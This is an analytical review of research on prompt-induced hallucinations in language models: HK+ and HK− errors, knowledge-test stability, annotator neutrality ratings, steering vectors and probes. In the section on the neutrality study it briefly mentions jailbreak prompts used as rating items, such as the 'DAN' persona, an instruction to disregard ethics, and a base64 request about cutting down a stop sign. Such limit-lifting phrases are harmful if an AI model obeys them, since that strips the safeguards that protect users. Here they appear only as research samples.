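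Researchers would have to compare the two conditions question by question as well as in total, because a prefix could turn some answers wrong and others right. Repeating the three-shot test with new worked examples would also help, by showing how many "known" questions the model gets wrong when neither the format nor the prefix changes. These checks would take little computing. Each extra condition requires about as much as one of the existing prompt settings, and Simhi and colleagues generated all their datasets and results in two to four weeks on a single graphics processor.

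The claim that the prefix causes the wrong answer is much safer for snowballing, because three worked examples are kept throughout. But snowballing involves false answers, so we can learn little from it about harmless text.

### How stable the knowledge labels are

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the details of the knowledge test affect which questions a model appears to know. They sorted 1,000 random TriviaQA questions into three groups, according to whether the model always, sometimes, or never answered correctly. They then changed one detail of the usual test at a time, trying a different set of three examples, no examples, temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, ten samples instead of five, and limits of 10 and 20 tokens.

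With the usual test, this makes eight configurations and 28 pairs. On average, two configurations put a question in the same group 93.6% of the time for Llama, 92.7% for Mistral and 92.2% for Gemma. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when one of the two configurations had no worked examples. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the method picks up a stable signal about what the model knows.

That seems fair as a general conclusion, but HK+ errors are rare enough for small instabilities to matter. Seven of the 28 pairs include the zero-shot configuration. If agreement in those seven was exactly 80%, the other 21 pairs agreed about 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. *HACK* does not report this breakdown, but it follows from the averages. So even between configurations with three worked examples, around 2% to 4% of questions changed groups. The HK+ errors that follow a truthful instruction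 make up between 2.7% and 3.5% of all TriviaQA questions, so the effect is about the same size as the disagreement between versions of the knowledge test that have no prefix.

The two figures measure slightly different things. A question changes groups if one of its five sampled answers goes wrong, whereas an HK+ error requires the greedy answer to change, which should happen less often. Some of the disagreement also involves questions the model mostly gets wrong, which could never become HK+ errors. Two of the configurations also had higher temperatures, which make answers more random. The comparison therefore doesn't show that HK+ errors are noise, but it makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

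The zero-shot result bears more directly on the missing control. Removing all three worked examples changed the label of about one question in five. Simhi and colleagues never tested a prompt with one example, so the effect of removing two could be anywhere from negligible to several times the HK+ rate. I suspect it is closer to the low end, because a single example shows the model that the answer should be short. Without any examples, a model may use its five tokens on the start of a sentence and never reach the answer, and this formatting failure would be counted as a lack of knowledge.

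### Questions that pass by luck

Selection is another problem, because a question can pass the knowledge test even if the model doesn't always answer it correctly. Suppose a model's sampled answers to a question are wrong 10% of the time. The chance that five sampled answers are all right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the greedy answer is also right, as it probably is, the question is more likely than not to count as known. If the researchers then sampled a sixth answer without any prefix, the model would get one in ten of these "known" questions wrong.

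However, the method chooses its final answer greedily, so this unreliability is not enough by itself to produce an HK+ error. The change of prompt must also reverse the greedy choice, and how large a shift that takes depends on the model's original probabilities. In the simplest case, where the answer is one token and has one serious rival, an error rate of 10% at temperature 0.5 means that the model's unadjusted probabilities are 75% for the right answer and 25% for the rival. Any change that raises the rival's probability relative to the right answer's by slightly more than a factor of three will reverse the choice. If the right answer had started at 99%, the factor would have to be about a hundred.

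*HACK* does not report how many questions like this there are, but the number of mixed results gives a rough idea. Llama had mixed results on 816 TriviaQA questions. If all of these were questions with a 10% error rate, there would be about 2,000 such questions, and about 1,180 of them would have passed the test, more than the 842 that turned wrong after a truthful instruction. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives about 1,600 unreliable questions that passed the test, compared with 835 errors.

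These estimates depend heavily on the assumed error rate. Many of the mixed results surely come from questions the model gets wrong much more than 10% of the time. Those questions rarely pass, so there may be fewer questions at 10% than the calculation suggests. But questions with a 5% error rate pass 77% of the time, so a given number of mixed results would imply more such questions. The calculation shows only that the pool of shakily known questions could be large enough to account for most of the HK+ errors.

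There is also some direct evidence that the pool exists. Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the models were of their answers after a prefix, and many of the correct answers to known questions had low certainty. A stricter knowledge test would help show how many HK+ errors come from weak knowledge. With thirty sampled answers instead of five, a question the model gets wrong 10% of the time would pass only about 4% of the time. If HK+ errors became much rarer among the questions that still passed, weak knowledge would explain most of the original errors.

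### Whether any change of wording would do

Almost any added text may have had a similar effect. If something about a particular prefix misled the model, very different prefixes should cause very different numbers of errors, but the differences between the four settings in *HACK* were modest. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues also report that slight variations on their prompts gave similar results in small trials.

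Simhi and colleagues cite several studies, the earliest from 2020, in which researchers reworded questions to test what a model knows. Such work has found that the same model can answer a question correctly under one paraphrase and incorrectly under another. It therefore isn't very surprising that text in front of the question can also affect whether the model answers correctly.

Simhi and colleagues (2024) also tried to correct errors by adding an extra instruction. One version of it corrected between 15% and 25% of the errors that had followed a truthful prefix, depending on the model and question set. The prefix and the instruction ask for almost the same thing, so their meaning is unlikely to explain why errors appeared after one and were corrected by the other. A more likely explanation is that these answers were already close to changing, and adding text switched some of them from right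 to wrong or from wrong to right.

Still, the wording of the prefix does make some difference. On Natural Questions, Llama got 979 known questions wrong after the Alice-Bob story and 835 wrong after the truthful instructions. Both prompts had one worked example, so the number of examples cannot explain the gap of 144. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Even at the lowest overlap Simhi and colleagues report between any two settings, about 1,000 questions would have failed under exactly one of the two prompts. If the wording made no difference, those questions would divide roughly evenly, and a typical gap would be around 30. (This test, too, is an addition to the published results.) The Alice-Bob story therefore seems to cause at least some extra errors, but the gap doesn't show how many of the other 835 errors would have occurred without any prefix.

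*HACK* includes one direct test of rewording. Simhi and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the pupil's plea about a school project, changing "a big school project" to "a major school project", for example. They then tested Mistral on Natural Questions with each version and found that its certainty in right answers and in wrong answers was similar under both. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the prompt's exact wording. But they don't report whether the same questions failed under both versions, so the test doesn't show how much a trivial rewording changes the answers by itself.

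Some of the new errors may be the same correct answers in different words. Every known question passed exact matching six times in the three-shot format, so the model's phrasing in that format must have been acceptable. If a new prompt leads the model to phrase the same answer differently, exact matching counts it as an error. This was a considerable problem with chat models, but the small manual check in *HACK* suggests that it explains few of the errors in the main rates.

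### What the overlap between settings rules out

Comparing the errors in different prompt settings gives the best argument that HK+ errors are not random slips that could have affected any question. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that a model got wrong in each of two settings and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.47.

They present these numbers as a sign that the settings produce different hallucinations, which is true, as a value of 1 would mean identical sets. But the numbers are also far higher than chance would give. If each setting made a model fail on 5% of known questions, independently of the other setting, 0.25% of questions would fail in both and 9.75% in at least one. The Jaccard similarity would then be about 0.026. With independent error rates of 14%, the highest in *HACK*, it would still be below 0.08. (Neither figure is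 in *HACK*.)

On TriviaQA, Llama failed on 842 known questions in the truthful setting and 767 in the persona setting. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, they would share about 41 questions. For sets of this size, a Jaccard similarity between 0.29 and 0.47 means they share about 360 to 515.

Some questions are therefore fragile, meaning that they tend to fail after quite different prefixes. To estimate roughly how many, suppose that a fixed share of the known questions is fragile, that each fragile question has the same chance of failing under any given prefix, and that the rest never fail. The reported overlaps then imply that a fragile question fails 45% to 64% of the time. If the overall error rate is 5%, then 8% to 11% of known questions would be fragile. The failure rates of real questions surely vary more smoothly than this, but the data seem closer to a smallish group of questions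 that each fail about half the time than to random errors or a fixed set of questions that always fail.

The overlap rules out pure chance, but it does not resolve the earlier objections. Questions that passed the knowledge test by luck would be prone to wrong answers under every prefix, which would produce this kind of overlap. Questions that the model can answer with three worked examples but not with one would have the same effect, because all four settings have only one. Consistent problems with answer matching would also add to the overlap. Flawed questions or wrong reference answers are a less likely explanation, because the questions that models get wrong differ a great deal between models.

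The kind of prefix also seems to affect the overlap less than expected. Simhi and colleagues report overlaps of 30% to 50% between the seven groups of prompts in the realistic setting, almost the same range as between the four main settings. The experiments are not strictly comparable, since those on realistic prompts also included chat models and used stricter filters. But three of the seven groups are short, similar requests for help, and if the theme of a prefix decided which questions failed, prompts with the same theme should share noticeably more errors. *HACK* gives only the overall range, so it doesn't show the overlap for two near-identical requests, which would be particularly useful here.

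### Three readings of "induced"

"The prefix induced the hallucination" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

Taken literally, the claim that the prefix causes the wrong answer means that the model would have answered correctly without it. This is plausible for some questions. When two settings produce equally many errors, the reported overlaps imply that the model correctly answers 36% to 55% of the questions it gets wrong in one setting when they are asked in the other. Both prompts include one worked example, so the answers to these questions depend on the prefix, or perhaps on which worked example comes with it. No published result shows that removing the prefix would restore the right answer to questions the model gets wrong in both settings.

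The prefix could also be one of many changes to the prompt that would have had a similar effect. Using a different worked example, leaving the example out or adding an irrelevant sentence might cause the wrong answer as readily as a request for accuracy. The similar error rates support this explanation, as do the answers that a second instruction corrected. If it is correct, a plain one-shot prompt should produce nearly as many errors as the neutral prefixes do. The extra errors after the Alice-Bob story suggest that some changes have a stronger effect than others, but the differences are modest.

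Finally, the prefix may reveal weak knowledge. On this view, the model answers wrongly mainly because its knowledge of the right answer was already weak, and the prefix only exposes that weakness. This is compatible with the prefix being one disturbance among many, and I think the two explanations together fit the overlap results best. The weak-knowledge explanation predicts that the model would most often fail on questions where the right answer had the narrowest lead in the knowledge test. Researchers could check this by recording the probability of the right answer before adding the prefix.

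Weak knowledge does not explain all of these errors, though. If a prefix only reversed a slight preference for the right answer, the wrong answer should be only slightly more probable than the right one. But in the chat version of Mistral, about a fifth of the HK+ errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Since the model had given six right answers to each of these questions, either the prefix or the change of format must have had a large effect.

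The less the errors depend on the particular prefix, the stronger the case for using it to study natural hallucinations. If that prefix is the cause, the results apply mainly to people who happen to write something similar. If the errors instead come from weakly held facts that many small changes to the prompt can disrupt, ordinary users should encounter them too, since they rarely phrase a question exactly as a benchmark does and almost never put three worked examples before it.

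## What have human annotators validated?

People could check three properties of an induced hallucination: whether the prefix is neutral, whether it is realistic (something users write), and whether the answer is false. The annotation study in *HACK* covers only neutrality. Annotators were not asked whether a real user would write the prompt, yet Simhi and colleagues present the study as a check on the "naturalism" of their realistic prompts. They later choose those prompts for their experiments on certainty because no other setting had its naturalness verified by a human study.

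A prompt's neutrality does not determine how realistic it is. One prompt in the study reads "You are a bilingual child whose language development is being monitored over time." It belongs to the group that the annotators found most neutral, but hardly anyone would type it before a trivia question. The study also contains jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. They are plainly not neutral, yet real users have shared many versions of one that tells the model to act as "DAN", short for "do anything now".

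### The neutrality study

Simhi and colleagues recruited four graduate students who were fluent in English and familiar with annotation tasks. They drew 12 questions at random from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and paired each with three types of prompt: one of their own neutral prompts, a jailbreak and a neutral persona. Each student rated 36 items, so each type of prompt received 48 ratings. Each type had five wordings, which the researchers rotated across the questions. The neutral personas tell the model who it is. The study did not test the persona setting of *HACK*, where the personas don't do this.

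The students were instructed to rate how neutral each prompt sounded, on a scale of 1 (very neutral), 2 (mostly neutral), 3 (slightly non-neutral), 4 (mostly non-neutral) and 5 (very non-neutral). They were to ignore the question's content and judge only whether the wording encouraged, suggested or framed a specific answer. The instructions included an example of a non-neutral prompt, which began "Answer the wrong answer", and a neutral one, which had only the word "Answer" before a question about colours.

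| Prompt type | Example | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | "You are a new media reporter from CNN." | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| Neutral prompt | "Please help me with the next questions!" | 2.56 | 1.13 |
| Jailbreak | An instruction never to apologise or add a disclaimer | 3.60 | 1.16 |

Simhi and colleagues analysed the ratings with three tests. The Friedman test ranks the three prompt types within each set of ratings and checks whether some types rank higher more often than expected by chance. It gave a chi-squared value of 29.23 (p < 0.001), so the students distinguished between the types. The paired t-test compares the average gap between two types with how much that gap varies from item to item. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test makes a similar comparison using the rank order of the gaps, so a few extreme ratings affect it less. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test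 both showed that the students rated the neutral prompts as significantly more neutral than the jailbreaks (p < 0.001), but neither showed a significant difference between the neutral prompts and the personas.

These p-values probably overstate the evidence a little. With three types of prompt, the Friedman statistic cannot exceed twice the number of sets of ratings it compares, so a value of 29.23 requires at least 15 sets. Averaging by student would have left four sets, and averaging by question would have left twelve. The test must therefore have treated each student's ratings as independent, although one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Still, the gap between neutral prompts and jailbreaks is about one point on a five-point scale, and other annotators would probably see it too.

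### What the ratings support

The neutral prompts scored as more neutral than jailbreaks, but this is weak evidence that they are neutral, because a polite request for help would almost certainly have done the same. One of the jailbreaks tells the model to disregard any moral or ethical implications. Another asks which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, and is written in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters.

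The average of 2.56 is less reassuring, because it lies between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral", marginally closer to the second. At least nine of the 48 ratings must be 3 or higher to produce that average, and with ratings this spread out, the actual number is probably closer to half.

It is also unclear what the students were rating. "Please help me with the next questions!" does not suggest any specific answer, so it should get a 1 if the instructions are read literally. Most of the jailbreaks should also get a 1, since an order not to apologise does not favour one answer to a trivia question over another. The students may have been rating something broader, such as how much pressure a prompt applies or how odd it sounds.

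The study did not include bare questions, with no prefix, which would have helped to settle this. If the students had rated bare questions at about 2.3, the neutral prompts would have added almost nothing to the rating, and 2.56 would mostly reflect how the students used the scale. A rating of about 1.1 would have meant that the prefixes made the questions sound noticeably less neutral.

Simhi and colleagues also give no figure for agreement between the annotators, though they write that the students "consistently distinguished" the three types. The Friedman result allows a rough check. Dividing it by its maximum gives Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. If the test used all 48 sets of ratings, the maximum is 96 and W is about 0.30. The students tended to rank the types in the same order, but with many exceptions. (W mixes differences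 between students with differences between questions and wordings, so it is no substitute for a proper agreement figure.)

The evidence for individual prompts is weaker still. Only two of the five neutral prompts differed significantly from jailbreaks in both the t-test and the Wilcoxon test: "Please help me with the next questions!" and "Could you help me with some tricky question?" The other three had mixed results, which Simhi and colleagues attribute to small samples, with eight ratings in most comparisons. This is plausible because one of the three, "Would you mind helping me with a question that's a bit tricky?", is almost the same as a prompt that passed, and there is no obvious reason people would find it less neutral. With eight ratings, a gap of one point would often fail to reach significance. If the researchers rotated the prompts evenly, three of them got eight ratings and two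 got twelve, so the two that passed may have been the ones with more ratings.

Simhi and colleagues found no significant difference between the neutral prompts and the personas, and take this to indicate "comparable perceived neutrality", but a small study can easily miss a real difference. The neutral prompts scored 0.23 points higher (less neutral) than the personas. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this gap is about −0.2 to 0.7. The neutral prompts could therefore be slightly more neutral than the personas, or less neutral by two thirds of the gap between the neutral prompts and jailbreaks. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then collect enough ratings for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

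### Which prompts the annotators rated

Simhi and colleagues say that the students rated "our five prompts presented in the main text", but the main text has no list of five. The closest match is the appendix's list of the seven groups of realistic prompts, which begins with the four requests for help.

The five prompts probably included Alice-Bob, which is fifth in the list, directly after the four requests. According to the caption, every prompt except the last is new. This does not fit the current list, which ends with the new paraphrases, but it would fit a list of five ending with Alice-Bob, a prompt that Simhi and colleagues had already used in 2024. The caption may therefore be left over from an earlier draft. However, they describe the five as "general-purpose help-seeking language", and Alice-Bob does not really ask for help. The individual ratings, which they say are in their supplementary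 materials, should show whether it was included.

If Alice-Bob was one of the five prompts, the average of 2.56 combines polite requests with a story written to apply subtle pressure. If Alice-Bob received eight ratings averaging 4, for example, the other four prompts would average 2.27, about the same as the personas. The requests for help might be more neutral than the published average suggests, and Alice-Bob much less neutral.

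More seriously, most of the prompts in *HACK* have no ratings. The students rated at most five of the 56 realistic prompts, and most likely none of the GPT-4o instructions or paraphrases, which probably make up most of the prompts behind the realistic error rates. The students did not rate the truthful instructions either, but this gap matters less than the one for Alice-Bob because a request to be accurate is hard to call misleading.

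### Whether real users write such prompts

For evidence that their prompts are realistic, Simhi and colleagues searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of real chatbot conversations, for similar wording. They give four examples, all from WildChat. Two users ask for help with maths, one of them writing "Hi, can you help me with some math?" A third wants some definitions for a master's thesis in postcolonial studies. The fourth asks for help with a "tricky question" about how many months have three letters in their name.

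These examples show that people do ask chatbots for help in this tone. Simhi and colleagues claim in the abstract of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that the change to the prompt "can happen in real-world settings", and the search supports this claim but doesn't show how often the change happens. Each collection holds about a million conversations, so a search for almost any ordinary phrase will find something, and the researchers report no counts.

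The requests in the examples also fit what follows them better than the experimental ones do. The user with the "tricky question" then poses a riddle, whereas in *HACK* the same word comes before ordinary trivia that the model can otherwise answer correctly. "Tricky" could reasonably signal that the obvious answer is wrong, which would be useful for a riddle but misleading for a question about Greenland's national animal. None of the four users asks a short factual question like those in the experiments.

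The prefix is also only one part of the prompt. For the base models, the full prompt also contains a worked example and the labels "question:" and "answer:", and it ends where the answer should begin. The search was for requests for help, so it doesn't show whether anyone writes prompts in this form. It also doesn't cover the GPT-4o instructions and their paraphrases. These may well resemble the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots, but such instructions would rarely appear in a log of what users type.

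*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier ways of inducing hallucinations, such as unusual prompts, long contexts and explicit personas (citing Simhi and colleagues, 2025), often reflect "adversarial or non-realistic usage patterns". The criticism is a single sentence in the paper's review of past research, with no data on what users write. It applies well to Alice-Bob and to prompts in the voice of a nervous grandmother, but poorly to "Please help me with the next questions!"

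The experiments in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* are meant to be closer to real use. The researchers showed three models pictures of objects and kept only the pictures where the model counted correctly. They then asked for a description with a number that was slightly too high, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. Averaged over errors of one to five objects, the models repeated the wrong number in 43% to 64% of their responses. The prompt is believable, since people do miscount, but it contains a false statement and so isn't neutral. Like Simhi and colleagues, the researchers offer no human ratings of how realistic their prompts are. Some of their tests also use errors much larger than an ordinary miscount. In one, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

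### Whether the answers are false

Simhi and colleagues also examined forty randomly selected answers that their program had counted as hallucinations. One was essentially right, and the matching rule had been too strict. That is an error rate of 2.5%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 13%. Llama's 842 errors on TriviaQA after a truthful instruction could therefore include anywhere from one or two correct answers to more than a hundred.

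The forty answers may also be weak evidence about HK+ errors in particular. Simhi and colleagues describe the check in their account of the knowledge test, before introducing any prefixes, and do not say how many of the forty were HK+. HK− errors are far more common, so if the researchers had sampled from all of Llama's wrong answers on TriviaQA, including those after a truthful instruction, only about four of the forty would have been HK+.

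This matters because exact matching is probably more likely to mislabel HK+ cases, where a new prompt can lead the model to reword a right answer it has produced before. This is less likely when the model has never produced the right answer. The small check therefore supports the main HK+ rates less strongly than "one in forty" suggests.

The researchers did this check themselves, comparing the model's answers with the reference answers. They do not mention looking for mistakes in the reference answers. For example, the reference answer to a question about who holds a record may have become wrong since the dataset was compiled. They also do not report checking the answers that the program accepted as correct.

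The filters used in the experiments on certainty do not show how many labels were wrong either, because they were strict enough to discard some real errors. For instance, they would discard the error if a model answered "Iraq" instead of "Iran". For the chat version of Gemma, the filters also discarded every reply that did not put the final answer between double asterisks, whether or not the answer was right. Simhi and colleagues say the filters proved effective when they examined cases by hand, but they do not report how many of the remaining answers were really false.

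Other researchers have had people judge the responses in more detail. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, used one model to rewrite prompts until another model hallucinated. A third model, the judge, scored each response from 0 (no hallucination) to 100. The researchers started from 500 prompts with source material attached. In the main experiment, the rewriting raised the average score from 29 to 79 when it targeted faulty interpretation or reasoning, and from 25 to 82 when it targeted additions that the source does not support.

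Since these scores came from a small model, Lee and colleagues tested them against human judgement. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read the judge's explanations for 40 responses. They rated 90% of the explanations correct and comprehensive for reasoning errors, and 95% for unsupported additions. Workers also judged which of two responses was worse. The majority agreed with the judge's order for all the pairs with reasoning errors and 85% of the pairs with unsupported additions. Workers agreed with each other less on this task (0.64) than on the explanations (0.85 and 0.95).

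An expert in language processing then scored 50 responses independently. The expert's score was within 10 points of the judge's for 45 of them, and the median difference was 4 points. Of the 41 responses that the judge had scored 80 or higher, the expert scored 35 at 80 or higher and only three below 70. The sample was small and there was only one expert, but this check is fuller than the one in *HACK* because it measures how much human and automatic judgements differ and includes agreement between annotators.

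A response can contain unsupported claims because the prompt asked for them. The rewriting model sometimes removed part of the source, deleted the instruction to rely on it, or requested details that the source did not contain. Lee and colleagues therefore used a model to help check whether each rewritten prompt was still fair, meaning that it was answerable and logically consistent, kept the source intact, and asked for nothing beyond it. Of the 219 prompts that passed, 89 (41%) still produced responses with unsupported claims. Those 89 failures are much harder to blame on the prompt. Lee and colleagues also warn that their scores do not measure how common hallucinations are in ordinary use.

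Answers in *HACK* are easier to fact-check than these longer responses because each has at most five tokens and contains one claim. A person with a search engine can usually verify one in a minute or two. Checking the forty answers probably took little more than an hour, so a much larger check would have been feasible.

### What a sufficient validation would include

The existing checks cover different parts of the method. The neutrality ratings cover five prompts, the chat-log search covers requests for help, and the forty answers came from prompts the researchers do not specify. No published HK+ error comes with human confirmation that its prefix was neutral, its prompt was realistic and its answer was false. A better study would apply all three checks to the same cases, chosen at random from every setting that contributes to the results.

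To test whether the prefixes are neutral, annotators should rate them alongside bare questions, which have no prefix, and the researchers should publish the ratings for each prompt and the agreement between annotators. If a difference of up to half a point from a bare question is acceptable, showing that a prefix stays within that limit would take roughly 90 pairs of ratings for each prefix, assuming ratings vary as much as they did in *HACK*. That is too many for 56 prompts but manageable for ten. Even good ratings would show only how neutral a prefix sounds to people, not whether it steers a model.

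To test whether the experiment's prompts are realistic, annotators could read them in full, mixed with factual questions from chat logs, and guess which ones real users wrote. If the annotators did little better than chance, the experimental prompts would at least look natural. The researchers should also count how often each kind of prefix occurs in a random sample of logged factual questions. With 1,000 questions, they could distinguish a wording that appears in 1% of questions from one that appears in 10%, which they can't do by searching for examples.

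To check whether the answers are false, several people should judge each one with a search engine, as the labelers did for HaluEval, and without seeing the reference answer or the program's verdict. They should judge both answers the program accepted and answers it rejected, and the rejected ones should all be HK+ errors. If 8 of 320 such errors turned out to be correct answers, the share would be the same 2.5% as in the original check, but the confidence interval would narrow to about 1% to 5%. The judges should also be able to mark a question as ambiguous or out of date, since then a mismatch with the reference doesn't show that the model was wrong.

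## What have induced cases shown about hallucination?

Simhi and colleagues conclude from their induced errors that a model often still has the right answer when it makes an HK+ error, that errors after different prefixes look alike inside the model, that different models fail on different questions, and that models make some errors with high certainty. The evidence is strongest that models fail on different questions. The other conclusions depend more on how the researchers selected and labelled the errors.

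### Steering and stored knowledge

If a model answers "Arctic fox" but has "polar bear" stored somewhere, a change to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) might bring out the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested this with steering, which adds a vector to some of the activations:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

E is the activation vector for the current question. F is the average vector over correct answers and H is the average over hallucinations, both taken at the last token of the answer. α sets the strength of the steering, and the researchers used 5. Suppose one coordinate averages 0.6 for correct answers and 0.4 for hallucinations. Steering then adds 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1 to that coordinate, whatever the question is, and the model continues its computation from the resulting vector, E′. Simhi and colleagues steered 48 attention heads, the components that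 pass information between tokens, choosing those whose activations best separated hallucinations from correct answers.

One steering vector was computed from HK+ errors and another from HK− errors, and each was tested on held-out errors of the same kind. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors, depending on the model and prompt setting. On Natural Questions, it corrected 7% to 23% of HK+ errors and 2% to 7% of HK− errors.

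Simhi and colleagues take this as evidence of stored knowledge because the added vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the name of Greenland's national animal. If the steered model answers "polar bear", the name must come from what it learned in training. This is convincing for most individual corrections, though some could be lucky guesses. For example, a model that changes its answer about which ocean the Java Trench is in could reach the right one by chance, because there are few other oceans.

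The gap between HK+ and HK− is weaker evidence than it looks. Because of how the researchers selected the questions, almost any disturbance should correct more HK+ errors than HK− errors. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the steering direction, but Simhi and colleagues report no such control. The samples are also small. Gemma made only 639 errors on TriviaQA after the truthful prefixes, which left about 128 for each test. Steering corrected about 25 of these, compared with 8 of the same number of HK− errors.

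Steering left most HK+ errors uncorrected. The model had answered each of these questions correctly six times in the knowledge test, so the failures don't show that it lacked the knowledge. A single average direction may be too crude to correct errors on topics as different as Greenland, geometry and ocean trenches. The steering method was also chosen to change few correct answers to wrong ones. In a trial with Llama, steering the attention heads corrected only 13% of HK+ errors and made about 2% of correct answers wrong, while steering the MLP layers corrected 32% but made about 15% wrong. The published success rates are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many answers the model has stored.

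The model may also have stored the correct answers to some HK− questions. Simhi and colleagues cite research led by Zorik Gekhman, a co-author of *HACK*, which found that a model can encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it. Such hidden knowledge could explain some of the HK− corrections. Steering corrects only a small percentage of HK− errors, but there are many more of them than HK+ errors. At the published rates, it would correct about 350 of Llama's HK− errors on TriviaQA and 140 of its HK+ errors after the truthful prefixes, so most of the corrected answers would be to questions that the model supposedly could not answer.

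Steering is less promising as a remedy. The HK+ vector also turned 4.5% of Llama's correct TriviaQA answers wrong in the truthful setting. Applied to every question Llama knew, it would spoil about 680 correct answers to repair about 140 errors. The balance is better for Mistral on Natural Questions, where it would spoil about 90 and repair about 160. To avoid this problem, Simhi and colleagues had already proposed a dynamic version in their April 2024 study that steers only when it seems necessary. They also found that vectors collected before a hallucination can work better than those collected after it. *HACK* uses vectors from the end of the answer, so it may understate what steering can do.

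### Corrections from a single sentence

The corrective instruction from the October 2024 paper is much simpler than steering. Simhi and colleagues tested it on 500 randomly chosen errors of each kind. The table compares the results with the steering results from *HACK*, using only the truthful setting.

| Model | Question set | HK+ corrected by steering | HK+ corrected by instruction | HK− corrected by steering | HK− corrected by instruction |
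|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 19.8% | 17.2% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 16.8% | 19.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 17.9% | 27.4% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 10.7% | 20.4% | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 18.6% | 16.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 23.0% | 34.2% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

The instruction corrected at least as many HK+ errors as steering did in most rows, and it corrected fewer HK− errors than steering in every row. This suggests that steering is not uniquely effective at revealing stored knowledge, because a one-sentence instruction that nearly repeats the original prefix works about as well.

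Simhi and colleagues found the contrast between HK+ and HK− with both wordings of the instruction they tried, so their claim that the exact wording is not crucial holds for the contrast. The size of the effect, however, can change greatly with the wording. After the false examples of the snowballing setting, the original instruction corrected 49% of Mistral's HK+ errors on TriviaQA, and a close paraphrase corrected 18%. Simhi and colleagues don't report how many correct answers the instruction turned wrong, so its net benefit is unknown.

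### Probes that work across prompt settings

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing its answers. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, to tell HK+ errors from correct answers. They used up to 1,000 examples of each and held back 30% for testing. The probes read the activations at the answer's final token in the model's 15th layer.

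When a probe trained on errors after one kind of prefix was tested on errors after another, its accuracy was less than five percentage points below that of a probe trained on the second kind, even though the two kinds of errors only partly involve the same questions. In an earlier, harder test, Simhi and colleagues trained on errors after false examples and tested on errors after the Alice-Bob story, and found an average loss of about five points. From results like these, they infer that the underlying mechanism is the same across settings and that researchers can use any of the prompts to study HK+ errors.

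That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Two errors can leave similar traces at the end of an answer even if they began differently. A probe could also rely on low certainty, which is common in wrong answers whatever the prefix. And the researchers arranged every setting in these tests, so the transfer shows that induced errors resemble other induced errors, but not whether a probe also transfers to natural ones.

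The overlap in errors between settings could make probes seem to transfer better than they do. When a model gets a question wrong under one prefix, it also gets it wrong under another roughly half the time, perhaps often with the same wrong answer. If the researchers split each dataset independently, about 30–45% of the errors in a cross-setting test would involve questions that were also errors in the probe's training data. A probe tested on the setting it was trained on has no such advantage. *HACK* doesn't say whether the researchers removed these shared questions, which would be an easy way to check for this effect.

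Probes are worse at telling HK+ from HK−. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort answers into correct, HK+ and HK−, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The classifier was right 60% to 70% of the time in the snowballing setting, but only about 50% in the milder settings. The activations therefore contain some information about why an answer is wrong, but a tool that relied on this classifier to decide whether to look up a fact or rephrase the prompt would often make the wrong choice.

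### Truth or recall

Probes may succeed because the model represents its own answer as false. They may instead succeed because the activations track recall, meaning whether the model retrieved an answer from a strong association or put one together from weaker ones. Recalled answers are usually true, so a probe for recall would look like a probe for truth in most tests.

Two results from the October 2024 paper fit the recall view better. In one experiment, Simhi and colleagues trained probes on a generic dataset, which paired each question with a true or false answer without checking what the model itself would say. One false answer gave Count Basie's main instrument as the trumpet instead of the piano. On the model's own errors, these probes always did worse than probes trained on HK+ errors from the same model. They should have worked well if the activations carried a strong general signal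 of truth.

In the other experiment, the probes used activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Probes trained on HK+ cases from the snowballing setting could predict which questions the model would get wrong. Since there was no answer yet, they must have relied on something other than an answer's truth, such as how readily the question brings up an answer or how confusing the false examples are. Probes trained on the generic dataset did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

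Neither result rules out a truth signal that appears once the answer is complete. A better test would use falsehoods that the model learned in training and now repeats fluently, because a probe for truth should flag them while a probe for recall should pass them as correct. These would be HK− errors with high certainty, a category that *HACK* defines but does not study in detail. Until someone separates truth from recall, it is safer to say that the model has the knowledge than that it knows its answer is wrong.

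### Different models fail on different questions

The three models passed the knowledge test on many of the same questions, but their HK+ errors overlapped much less. The Jaccard similarity between the sets of questions that two models passed was about 0.82 for TriviaQA and 0.64 for Natural Questions. Among questions that both models passed, the similarity between their HK+ errors was only 0.09 to 0.16.

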